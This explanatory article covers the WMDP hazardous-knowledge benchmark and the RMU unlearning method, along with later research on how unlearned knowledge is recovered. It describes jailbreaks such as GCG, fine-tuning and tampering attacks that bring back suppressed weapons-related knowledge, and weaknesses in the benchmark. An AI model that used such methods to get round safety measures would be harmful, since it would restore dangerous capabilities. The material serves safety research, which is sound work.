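# Willie Neiswanger and the WMDP study of hazardous knowledge and unlearning

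## What the WMDP study is, and how Neiswanger is connected to it

The WMDP study is a 2024 paper about language models, the systems behind chatbots, and knowledge that would help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. The study released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that serves as a stand-in for such knowledge, and Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), a method for removing that knowledge from a model. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation in San Francisco, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, led the work with many partners. Willie Neiswanger, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), is connected to the study indirectly, through a later paper he co-authored in 2025 on unlearning, the removal of chosen knowledge from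 a trained model. The first author of that paper, a USC researcher, also co-authored the WMDP study. Neiswanger himself is not a WMDP author.

In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to provide a public test of hazardous knowledge in AI models. In October 2023 a White House executive order had called for investigation into whether AI could help malicious actors develop weapons. AI companies and government institutes were already building tests for this, but they kept the tests private, and each test covered only a few specific routes to harm. Outside researchers had no common test and no agreed way to show that a method for removing hazardous knowledge worked. Li, Pan and colleagues spent more than $200,000 on questions that they could safely publish. In its release announcement, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety credits a "consortium of experts"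 and gives the number of questions as 4,157. The current version of the paper has 3,668.

### The authorship record

The preprint lists 57 authors from 23 institutions. Nathaniel Li of the Center for AI Safety and Alexander Pan of the University of California, Berkeley come first. Alexandr Wang, then the chief executive of Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, come last, in the positions that usually go to senior advisers. The version published that July in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists 46 authors. It drops eleven people from the preprint's list and adds no one, though the two lists spell one surname differently. Neiswanger is on neither list, and he is not among the 24 people and two firms thanked in the acknowledgements.

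Author lists can leave out people who helped, so Neiswanger's own announcements are another place to look for a connection. WMDP came out as a preprint in March 2024, but it is not among the work he announced that year. In February he announced a paper on shutting down a tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, without damaging it, and in March he announced one on uncertainty in neural networks that approximate the equations of physics.

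### Xiaoyuan Zhu

Xiaoyuan Zhu, listed nineteenth, is the only one of the 57 authors who gives USC as an affiliation. In 2025 a Xiaoyuan Zhu at USC wrote three papers with Neiswanger. The June paper was about ways to audit companies that sell access to language models, the August paper was about unlearning, and the October paper presented a suite of models for studying how language models memorise text.

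This is probably the same Zhu, but the match is based only on name, university and subject. The ALLeGRo Lab, Robin Jia's language processing research group at USC, lists Zhu as an undergraduate and names the August unlearning paper as Zhu's work, but does not mention WMDP. dblp, a large computer science bibliography, lists WMDP and all three of the 2025 papers under *Xiaoyuan Zhu*, but warns that this heading covers everyone of that name. The same list includes papers on helicopter control, electric-vehicle transmissions and brain-computer interfaces, and its oldest entry dates from 1994.

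The June and August papers list the same USC email address for Zhu, so the same person worked on both. The WMDP paper gives only a shared project address, which can't confirm that its Zhu is also that person. If it was someone else, then two people with the same name at the same university coincidentally published on unlearning hazardous knowledge within a year and a half. Either way, Neiswanger had no recorded role in the 2024 study, but if there was only one Zhu, he later worked with one of its authors.

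The June paper gives a fair idea of the kind of problem Neiswanger works on, though it isn't about unlearning. Many people use a language model through an API, an interface to a model running on someone else's computers, and can't see which model answers. A provider might quietly substitute a cheaper version or one that has been tampered with. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) devised a statistical check for models whose weights are public. The tester sends each question once to the provider and many times to a genuine copy of the model, scores every answer by how expected its words are under the genuine model, and finds where the provider's answer ranks among the genuine ones. If the two models are identical, these ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many questions, so an uneven spread is evidence of a substitution. With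 the same number of paid queries, the check caught substitutions more reliably than the two alternatives the team tried, including cases where the substitute had undergone harmful extra training.

Neiswanger came to such problems from research on machine learning for decisions about expensive experiments. He took his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Eric Xing, then was a postdoctoral researcher with Stefano Ermon at Stanford. Both universities are among the 23 institutions on the WMDP paper, but both are large, so this isn't evidence of a link. In much of his research, a statistical model predicts the result of each possible experiment, with an error bar, and an algorithm uses both to choose which experiment to run next. This works only if the error bars are accurate, so he has also written a good deal on uncertainty, including whether events that a model gives an 80% chance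 happen about 80% of the time. He has applied these methods to fusion and to the search for new catalysts. Unlearning first appears in his work in 2025.

### Hazardous knowledge and unlearning

Hazardous knowledge, in this context, means whatever would help someone build or use a biological, chemical or cyber weapon. Much of it is dual-use, meaning that it serves both good and bad ends, just as knowing how to pick a lock helps both a burglar and someone who is locked out. One example is research on viral vectors, which are viruses that scientists alter to carry genes into cells. Gene therapy needs this research, but Li and colleagues judge that wide public access to it could do harm.

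Someone who defends a power grid against hackers has to know how hackers attack one, and Li and colleagues concede that removing this knowledge from a model may hurt defenders as much as attackers. They propose giving the public the model without the knowledge and giving approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. The provider would then have to verify who its customers are and what they want, which is also hard.

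A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train it to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. If the text includes locksmiths' manuals, the trained model can answer questions about locks, although no single weight holds the answers. When the model processes a sentence, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. The activations change with every sentence, while the weights stay the same. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts. It changes the weights, and therefore the activations.

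If a developer does not want a model to teach burglary, one option is to filter burglary manuals out of the training data. This is the most natural approach, but sorting that much text is difficult, and an existing model would have to be retrained from scratch, which is very expensive. The filtering may also not last, because some providers let customers fine-tune a model through the API, and a customer could use that access to train the model on the manuals.

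Developers more often train the model to refuse. They fine-tune it on examples until it responds to a request for burglary lessons with an apology. Li and colleagues described this in 2024 as the primary safeguard in use. The knowledge is still in the weights, however, and people keep finding jailbreaks, which are wordings or strings of odd characters that get past the refusal. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge itself, so that even a jailbroken model can't explain how to pick a lock. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, including Neiswanger, make the same case for unlearning in their August 2025 paper, *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*.

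Most recent methods carry out unlearning by fine-tuning on two sets of texts. The forget set shows the method what to remove, here the locksmiths' manuals. The retain set shows it what to keep, for instance ordinary encyclopedia articles. Zhu and colleagues write the general recipe like this:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\left[\ell_{adv}(x;\theta)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\left[\ell_{reg}(x;\theta)\right]$$

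Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $D_f$ for the forget set and $D_r$ for the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over the texts $x$ in a set. The first loss, $\ell_{adv}$, shrinks as the model gets worse on the forget set. The second, $\ell_{reg}$, is smaller the better the model keeps its ability on the retain set. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights to minimize the sum of the two. Methods differ mainly in how they define these losses. RMU defines both on the model's activations, which it disturbs on the forget set and preserves on the retain set.

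How well unlearning works depends a lot on the texts in the forget set. Nobody can collect every document that touches on lock-picking, so the set is only a sample, and the method has to generalise from the manuals in it to everything similar that the model has read. A sample that is too narrow leaves much of the knowledge in place, while one that is too broad may also remove ordinary knowledge about doors and hardware.

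Unlearning first addressed a rather different problem, privacy. When a person asks a company to delete their records, the company knows exactly which records they are. It could, at least in principle, retrain its model without them, and the retrained model would provide a clear standard of success. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, similarly says that the unlearned model should behave like one trained on the same data minus the part to be forgotten. Most early methods therefore erased particular samples or facts, according to Li and colleagues.

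The standard is much harder to apply to hazardous knowledge. The relevant documents are scattered through the training data in unknown numbers, and leaving them all out might not be enough, because a model could still infer some of the hazardous knowledge from harmless texts. Li and colleagues therefore test whether, after unlearning, a model's accuracy falls on the WMDP questions and holds steady on tests of general ability, chiefly MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

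That is a practical standard, but a weaker one than Liu's. A model can fail a question because the knowledge is gone or because the altered weights keep it out of the model's answers, and the score is the same in both cases. The difference matters most when someone else can fine-tune the model, because blocked knowledge may come back with very little further training.

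## The 2024 study: the WMDP questions and the RMU method

Li and colleagues designed WMDP as both a public measure of hazardous knowledge and a benchmark for unlearning methods. Researchers still use it to test such methods. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, compares a new method with RMU on the WMDP questions.

A good enough public set of questions and answers about weapons would help someone build one. Li and colleagues therefore left instructions for actual weapons out of WMDP and asked about closely related knowledge, such as expert-level virology. They hoped that a model that had lost this knowledge would be unable to supply the instructions either. WMDP also leaves out general biology and basic computer security, which are harmless and which a model should keep.

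### How experts wrote the questions

The question writers were academics and technical consultants in the three fields. They began with threat models, which describe the steps an attacker would take and where a language model might help. In biology, the steps run from the first idea through design, construction and testing to release. In a cyberattack, the attacker gathers information about the target, finds a weakness, writes code to exploit it, breaks in, and keeps control of the machine without anyone noticing. In chemistry, the attacker has to obtain materials, make and purify the substance, move it undetected and use it. The experts then wrote four-choice questions about what someone would need to know to carry out these steps.

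The question writers looked for knowledge that is a "precursor, neighbor, or component" of the hazardous kind. Research on altering known viruses is a precursor to designing new ones, so a model without knowledge of the first should also be a poor guide to the second. Neighbours matter most in chemistry, where questions on a single topic can range from harmless to very sensitive, and the writers picked ones near the boundary. A cyberweapon has several components, including one that spreads it and one that does the damage, and a question can cover one of them without describing the whole. Many components also have innocent uses. The writers preferred the mainly offensive ones, because removing a model's knowledge of how to defend a network would leave everyone worse off.

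At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. If an expert thought a question gave away sensitive information, the team dropped it immediately. Most of these concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts judged each question in those fields for sensitivity. Outside lawyers then helped the team check the question set against US export control law. Each question cost about $50.

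The first version had 2,225 questions on cybersecurity, 1,520 on biology and 412 on chemistry. Nearly two thirds of the cybersecurity questions concern finding weaknesses and writing code to exploit them. Li and colleagues think this is often the hardest part of an attack and that language models could help a lot with it. They dropped 489 questions before publishing the study at ICML and do not explain why.

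### What a high or low score means

The model gives each of the letters A to D a score, and the letter with the highest score counts as its answer. Guessing would get 25% right.

A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer questions about the parts of a weapon probably can't help anyone assemble it, but one that answers them well may still be unable to put the steps in order. It may also have memorised the answers, since many of the biology questions come from freely available papers that were probably in its training data. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, scored 82% on biology, 52% on cybersecurity and 60% on chemistry in the first version. Li and colleagues would treat scores like these as a reason to look closer, for example by having biosecurity experts test the model at length.

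After unlearning, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks hazardous knowledge, because the knowledge may only be blocked. Li and colleagues therefore also looked for other signs that it was gone.

### From CUT to RMU

The first version of the study used Contrastive Unlearn Tuning (CUT). CUT draws on representation engineering, which is research on changing a model's behaviour by changing its activations. Li and colleagues gave the model one prompt describing it as a novice in a hazardous subject and another describing it as an expert. They then subtracted the expert activations from the novice ones to get a list of numbers representing the direction from expert to novice. They fine-tuned the model to shift its activations in that direction when it processed hazardous texts, hoping it would handle those texts as a novice would.

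CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and the direction turned out not to matter much. Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have trouble processing very large activations from an earlier one. RMU therefore replaces the "novice minus expert" direction with a random one. On Yi-34B, one of the test models, CUT reduced accuracy on the biology questions to 30.9% and RMU reduced it to 30.7%, although the two versions of the test differ slightly. Copies of the paper that describe CUT still circulate, so readers may find either method under the same title.

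RMU starts with two copies of the model. One stays frozen to record the original activations, and fine-tuning changes the other. The developer picks a layer $\ell$ and draws a random number between 0 and 1 for each of its activations. Rescaling these numbers to form a vector of length 1 gives the direction $\mathbf{u}$, which stays the same throughout. Multiplying $\mathbf{u}$ by a chosen number $c$ gives a target, $c \cdot \mathbf{u}$, that is unrelated to the meaning of any text.

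The forget loss measures how far the activations on hazardous texts are from this target:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f \sim D_{\text{forget}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\cdot\mathbf{u}\right\|_2^2\right]$$

Here $x_f$ is a text from the forget set and $L_f$ is its length in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. $M_{\text{updated}}(t)$ is the changing copy's activations at token $t$ in layer $\ell$. The double bars with the small 2s mean squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two lists. The loss reaches zero when every token of every hazardous text produces the same meaningless activations.

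The retain loss compares the changing copy with the frozen one on harmless texts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim D_{\text{retain}}}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r}\left\| M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\right\|_2^2\right]$$

It starts at zero, because at first the two copies are identical, and it grows as fine-tuning disturbs the model's handling of ordinary text. RMU minimises a weighted sum of the two:

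$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\cdot\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much damage to ordinary text the developer will accept in exchange for forgetting.

Suppose a layer has only two activations (real layers have thousands) and each set contains a single token. Let $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $(6, 8)$, and let $\alpha = 10$. The hazardous token starts with activations $(1, 2)$ and the harmless one with $(2, 1)$. The forget loss is $(1-6)^2 + (2-8)^2 = 61$ and the retain loss is 0, for a total of 61.

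A crude change to the weights might move the hazardous token to $(6, 8)$ but also move the harmless one to $(5, 5)$. The forget loss falls to 0, but the retain loss rises to $3^2 + 4^2 = 25$. Multiplying the retain loss by $\alpha$ gives a total of 250, much worse than leaving the model alone. A more careful change might move the hazardous token to $(5, 7)$, increasing its activation length from about 2.2 to about 8.6, and the harmless one only to $(2.1, 1)$. The forget loss is now 2 and the retain loss 0.01, for a total of 2.1. Fine-tuning searches for changes like this one, which separate the two sorts of text.

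In practice, Li and colleagues compute the loss at layer $\ell$ alone and change the weights only in that layer and the two before it. This saves memory, which matters for large models. To remove knowledge of both biology and cybersecurity, they alternate updates between the two subjects. The settings need tuning for each model. In the first version, a search over possible values led to an $\alpha$ of 5,000 for Zephyr-7B, another of the test models, and 7 for Yi-34B.

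RMU trains on texts about the same subjects as the WMDP questions, but never on the questions themselves. For biology, though, the forget set consists of the research papers that the experts used to write the questions. The cybersecurity forget set is less closely tied to the test. Li and colleagues searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and had a language model rate each passage from 0 to 10 for detail about attacks. They kept passages that scored at least 9. The retain set for both subjects is Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

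### Results on three models

Li and colleagues tested RMU on three open models, Zephyr-7B, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B. They also tested three older unlearning methods on Zephyr-7B. LLMU trains a model to do badly on the forget set and to give random answers there. SCRUB pushes a model's predictions away from those of a frozen copy on the forget set and keeps them close on the retain set. SSD finds the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set and shrinks them.

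The table gives scores before and after unlearning. In MT-Bench, a conversation test, GPT-4 grades a model's replies from 1 to 10. The "removed" columns show the share of accuracy above chance (25%) that the model lost. Zephyr-7B, for instance, began 38.7 points above chance on biology and lost 32.5 of them, or 84%.

| Model and method | WMDP biology, % | Removed | WMDP cybersecurity, % | Removed | MMLU, % | MT-Bench |
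|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, RMU | 63.7 → 31.2 | 84% | 44.0 → 28.2 | 83% | 58.1 → 57.1 | 7.33 → 7.10 |
| Yi-34B, RMU | 75.3 → 30.7 | 89% | 49.7 → 29.0 | 84% | 72.6 → 70.6 | 7.65 → 7.59 |
| Mixtral-8x7B, RMU | 74.8 → 34.0 | 82% | 52.0 → 30.8 | 79% | 68.2 → 67.1 | 8.30 → 8.17 |
| Zephyr-7B, LLMU | 63.7 → 59.5 | 11% | 44.0 → 39.5 | 24% | 58.1 → 44.7 | 7.33 → 1.00 |
| Zephyr-7B, SCRUB | 63.7 → 43.8 | 51% | 44.0 → 39.3 | 25% | 58.1 → 51.2 | 7.33 → 1.43 |
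| Zephyr-7B, SSD | 63.7 → 50.2 | 35% | 44.0 → 35.0 | 47% | 58.1 → 40.7 | 7.33 → 5.48 |

RMU removed about four fifths or more of the above-chance accuracy in every case and lowered MMLU scores by only one or two points. The older methods removed much less and did far more harm. After LLMU, Zephyr-7B could no longer hold a conversation. The comparison somewhat favors RMU, because SCRUB and SSD come from research on image classifiers and Li and colleagues had to adapt them. They also note that SCRUB is known to perform poorly when a developer lacks most of the relevant training data, as was the case here. Still, these were the methods available, and RMU outperformed them by a large margin.

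Li and colleagues used linear probes to check whether the knowledge was still inside the model. A linear probe is a simple program that multiplies each of a model's activations by a number and adds up the results to choose an answer. If the activations contain the right answer but the model doesn't give it, a probe may still find it. The researchers trained probes at every layer of the model on half the questions and tested them on the other half, and the probes did only slightly better than chance.

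Li and colleagues take this as a sign that RMU does more than hide the knowledge, but the evidence is weaker than they suggest, because a probe can only find an answer that the model has already computed in a simple form. RMU changes the weights of three layers and leaves the rest unchanged, including those of the later layers that the disturbed activations disrupt. The unchanged weights may still hold a good deal of knowledge that the model can't use for now. Li and colleagues raise the same worry, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

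They also tried to jailbreak Yi-34B with GCG, a program that searches for a string of odd characters to add to a request. They reworded one biology question and one cybersecurity question so that the original model refused to answer. GCG got the original model to answer within 50 steps. After unlearning, the model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on a powerful chip. In the release announcement, Li and colleagues say that jailbreaking fails to draw out hazardous information after unlearning. Two questions and one kind of attack are thin support for such a general claim, and in the paper they describe the experiment as qualitative.

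Finally, Li and colleagues checked the assumption behind WMDP, that removing nearby knowledge also removes the dangerous knowledge. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and unlearning lowered accuracy on these as well as on the public questions. This is the study's best evidence that WMDP works as a proxy, at least in biology. The test is fairly lenient, however, because the withheld questions were written through the same process as the public ones.

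### Limits and structured access

RMU removes too much knowledge. Models did about as well as before on MMLU's college biology and college computer science questions, but much worse on virology and computer security, including introductory textbook material. CUT had the same fault in the paper's first version, where Yi-34B fell from 56.6% to 27.7% on virology and from 84% to 46% on computer security. Such losses barely change the overall MMLU score because it averages over 57 subjects.

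Part of the cause is the retain set, which consists of Wikipedia articles on all kinds of subjects and so contains little that helps separate harmless virology from hazardous virology. Li and colleagues collected harmless texts on biology and computing for this purpose, but RMU worked better without them, apparently because texts so close to the forget set taught the model some of what it was supposed to forget. They published these texts in the hope that later methods would make better use of them.

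RMU also damaged related knowledge when the subject removed had nothing to do with weapons. In a side experiment, Li and colleagues used it to remove knowledge of law from Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on MMLU's international and professional law questions fell from 56.7% to 27.8%. Accuracy on jurisprudence, which the model was supposed to keep, fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, a loss of about three quarters of its above-chance accuracy. Removing physics or economics caused smaller losses in neighbouring subjects.

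Li and colleagues propose structured access, in which approved users who need the knowledge removed by unlearning could still use the original model. OpenAI had already given outside testers versions of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. Li and colleagues expect structured access to matter most in cybersecurity. In biology, they think a model could lose more knowledge, such as the history of bioweapons programmes, without much harm to defenders.

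The researchers did not try to make models unlearn chemistry because they were unsure whether the gain in safety would outweigh the damage to a model's general abilities. They used the chemistry questions only to measure what a model knows.

Relearning is the most serious limit. Li and colleagues applied CUT to Mistral-7B, the model from which Zephyr-7B was made, and then fine-tuned it on cybersecurity texts. Its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions recovered. A company that serves a model through an API controls the weights, so it can partly defend against this by running unlearning again after a customer's fine-tuning, before the customer can use the result. If the weights are public, anyone can download the model, fine-tune it and use the result without repeating the unlearning. Li and colleagues say their work does not address the risk from such models.

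## How the study was received and how well unlearning held, 2024 to 2026

WMDP quickly became one of the standard tests for unlearning. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) looked at 72 unlearning papers from 2024 in a public reading list and found that 31% used either WMDP or TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. Li and colleagues had warned that "benchmarking on only WMDP may yield a false sense of model safety after unlearning", but Thaker and colleagues found several papers that tested only on WMDP.

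Researchers were still using both the test and RMU in 2026. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) uses RMU and a later variant as its main baselines. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) reports that its method brings WMDP scores close to chance.

### Questions with guessable answers

A model can get many WMDP questions right without knowing the subject. According to *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024), the longest option is correct in 42% of the biology questions. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) scored 46% by always choosing the longest option, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Options such as "All of the above" are also usually right. Gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, answered 172 questions correctly in all 24 possible orders of the options. It got 39 of these right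 in every order even with the question hidden.

Some of the cybersecurity questions have the same fault. One asks what the "max_len" setting of a testing tool does, and the answer is that it sets the maximum length of a test input. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) examines 28 questions after an attempt to restore a model's lost knowledge. Accuracy had risen on 21 of them. The correct option was the longest in 11 of those 21, but in only one of the other seven. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that some of the recovered accuracy comes from skill at guessing.

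A model that always picked the longest option would score about 46% without any knowledge of biology, yet in the 2024 results the three test models scored between 30.7% and 34% after RMU. RMU had probably removed some of their ability to take this kind of test, as well as some of their knowledge of biology.

O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two stricter versions of the biology test. For the first, they dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. For the second, which has 1,076 questions, they measure the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusted for length, instead of showing it all the options together.

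Better questions would still not show how much a model could help an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues point out that WMDP tests factual knowledge, while a real biological threat may also depend on a model's ability to interpret images and use software tools. *K-Bench* (2026), a test of unlearning in AI agents, raises the related problem that methods which change a model's weights rely on the assumption that answers to test questions reveal what the model still knows.

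A simple filter can lower a model's WMDP biology score about as much as RMU does. Thaker and colleagues trained one to recognise WMDP questions, without changing the model. Zephyr-7B scored 31.7% on biology with the filter and 31.2% after RMU. The filtered version scored much higher than the RMU version on MMLU's virology questions (49.4% against 25.9%), but slightly lower on MMLU as a whole (54.1% against 57.1%). The filter was much less effective than RMU on cybersecurity, where the model scored 39.8% against 28.2%, even though the filter had the advantage of being trained on half of the WMDP questions. Since the filter removed no knowledge from the model, a low WMDP score doesn't prove that unlearning has removed any.

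They also changed harmless MMLU questions by replacing one wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2". This should not make a question harder, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did better on the changed questions. After RMU, the same change lowered the model's accuracy by nearly 30 points on college biology and by 28 points across MMLU, to near chance. The term is common in the forget set, and its presence alone seems to have disrupted the model, whatever the question was about.

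### Removed or hidden?

The main dispute is whether RMU and similar methods remove hazardous knowledge or only make it harder to reach. Li and colleagues had already seen accuracy recover when they fine-tuned a model on cybersecurity texts after CUT, but the texts might have taught it the subject again. Later researchers designed tests that could distinguish relearning from the recovery of knowledge still in the model.

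Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on general, public information related to the WMDP questions, after checking that it contained none of the answers. They then asked 70 questions without the multiple-choice options and had GPT-4 grade the replies from 1 to 10. Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Three unlearning methods lowered this to between 1 and 1.67, and relearning from the public information raised it to between 5.08 and 5.2. In these tests, unlearning trained only a small set of added weights, which Hu and colleagues found easier to undo. Relearning also reversed unlearning by full fine-tuning. With one method, the average fell to 1.27 and then rose to 6.2.

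Relearning easily restored the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU on multiple-choice questions, but Hu and colleagues could not get the model to complete sentences on the subject again.

A toy experiment in the same paper suggests how training on a text can bring back unlearned information the text doesn't contain. The researchers trained a model on lists of common names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn the names. Further training on lists that stopped at "Anthony" brought "Mark" back in every test if the pair had originally appeared seven times, in 23% of tests if three times, and in none if once. Unlearning had made the model less likely to produce each name but had left the link between them.

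Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the fact, the weights should be the same, apart from chance variation, as they would be if the other year were correct. In symbols:

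$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the trained model's weights, $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, and $Y$ for the answer. Mutual information, $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

Deeb and Roger estimate this indirectly. They apply unlearning to a set of unrelated facts, fine-tune the model on four fifths of them and test it on the remaining fifth. Learning some of the facts can't teach the others, so any that come back must have been in the weights all along. To get unrelated facts from WMDP, they discarded near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity. They measure success by the recovery rate:

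$$\text{Recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

Both accuracies are for facts left out of the retraining. Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3 8B. For every unlearning method they tested, including RMU, they found a recovery rate of at least 88% when the model had learned the facts in its original training and unlearning had done little other damage. They also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released, so the result can't be explained by a poor reimplementation of RMU.

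The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing alone gives a score of 25%. If the original model scored 60%, for example, recovering 88% of that would mean a score of about 53%, which is roughly four fifths of the original accuracy above chance.

Results differed for made-up birthdays that Deeb and Roger had recently taught the model by fine-tuning. Two of the methods kept the recovery rate below 35%, but RMU did not. Deeb and Roger warn that tests on freshly taught facts may make unlearning look sturdier than it is. TOFU, the other popular test, uses such facts. Their own method needs separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a general skill such as coding.

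Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, compared eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They tested each method in eleven ways, five that changed only the model's input and six that changed its activations or weights. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP biology questions for the original model and four of the methods. LAT trains the model further while its activations are disturbed, which is meant to make unlearning hold better. Representation rerouting, also called circuit breaking, turns the activations on hazardous texts away from their original direction. TAR trains a model to resist tampering.

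| Method | WMDP biology, % | Highest after changes to input, % | Highest after changes to model, % | MMLU, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 75 | 71 | 64 | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 | 59 | 6.8 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 | 60 | 7.1 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 | 61 | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 | 54 | 1.2 |

After RMU, changes to the input restored only about a fifth of the original model's above-chance accuracy, while changes to the model itself restored about 70%. Every method that left the model usable lost most of its effect within 16 steps of fine-tuning. RMU held up best of these, and the others ended between 64% and 71%. TAR held up better still, but it left the model barely able to carry on a conversation, with an MT-Bench score of 1.2.

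### Why changing a few layers is not enough

RMU's design helps to explain both why it resists prompts fairly well and why fine-tuning undoes it. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, worked out what happens after the disturbed layer. If unlearning has succeeded, the activations for every hazardous token are close to the target $c\mathbf{u}$, whatever text came before. The model's scores for possible next tokens are then approximately

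$$\mathbf{W}\,g(c\mathbf{u} + \boldsymbol{\epsilon})$$

where $g$ stands for all the later layers, $\mathbf{W}$ for the final step that turns activations into scores, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ for a small random error. The text itself has dropped out of the formula. The scores are therefore partly random, the model has little confidence in any particular token, and it produces wrong answers or nonsense.

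This may also be why GCG failed to jailbreak the unlearned model in the 2024 study. GCG improves its string of odd characters by estimating which changes would bring the model closer to answering. If the activations hardly depend on the text, GCG gets little information about which changes help. Its failure is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

RMU leaves $g$ as it was, so the later layers keep whatever they learned in training. Fine-tuning only has to bring the activations back to roughly where they were, without teaching the model virology again. Because RMU pushes the activations for all hazardous texts toward the same target, a correction that works for some texts will probably work for many others. That would explain why Deeb and Roger could recover facts that they had left out of the retraining. O'Brien and colleagues quote earlier research that describes fine-tuning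 in general as putting a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath.

Dang and colleagues also found that RMU works less well in the middle and later layers. Activations there can already be longer than $c$, and when they are, the forget loss doesn't converge. Their variant, Adaptive RMU, sets the target's length to a multiple of the original activations' length. It unlearns effectively in most layers and lowers accuracy on the forget set more than RMU does. But it still works by disturbing activations, so there is little reason to expect its unlearning to survive fine-tuning better than RMU's.

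### Replies and sturdier methods

Li and colleagues limited their claim to models that a company serves through an API, and RMU does reasonably well in that setting. In tests by Che and colleagues, changes to the input raised the RMU model's score by only eight points. But Deeb and Roger note that people have jailbroken RMU models with hand-written prompts, even though the models resist many automated attacks.

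Such a company can also use the fine-tuning results as a cautious estimate of what users might one day achieve with prompts nobody has thought of yet. Che and colleagues tested 65 unlearned versions of their model, and on 64 of them fine-tuning recovered at least as much accuracy as the best of the five input tests.

Other researchers have tried to make unlearning more durable. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes relearning more to sentence structure than to topic, and specifically to forget sets that repeat the same sentence patterns. Breaking up these patterns consistently suppressed relearning, sped up unlearning and did less damage to the model's other abilities. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an older method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After an extensive search for suitable settings, they found that fine-tuning the protected model gave the same accuracy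 as fine-tuning the original. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers have proposed dozens of defences against tampering in the past few years, but that safeguards remain fragile.

### Filtering the training data

If unlearning leaves knowledge in the weights, an alternative is to keep it out from the start. O'Brien and colleagues tried this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

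The researchers began with a list of keywords that a language model had drawn from the WMDP biology forget set. Any document with at least two of the keywords could go to a small classifier, which checked whether it was about hazardous biology. More than 90% of documents did not need this check, and the classifier added less than 1% to the computation for training. In the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the keywords flagged, about 8% of the total. They used the classifier only in the final phase, for the more weakly filtered model.

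The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general knowledge. They did no better than chance on the version of the biology test that scores each answer separately, but circuit breaking produced slightly lower scores than filtering on multiple-choice questions. This may be because a filtered model lacks the facts but can still guess from clues in the options, while circuit breaking may also disrupt that ability.

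Filtering had a much larger advantage under fine-tuning. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology papers, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. The test was demanding because the papers came from the WMDP forget set, the source of many of the benchmark's questions. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, but it had no effect on the filtered models.

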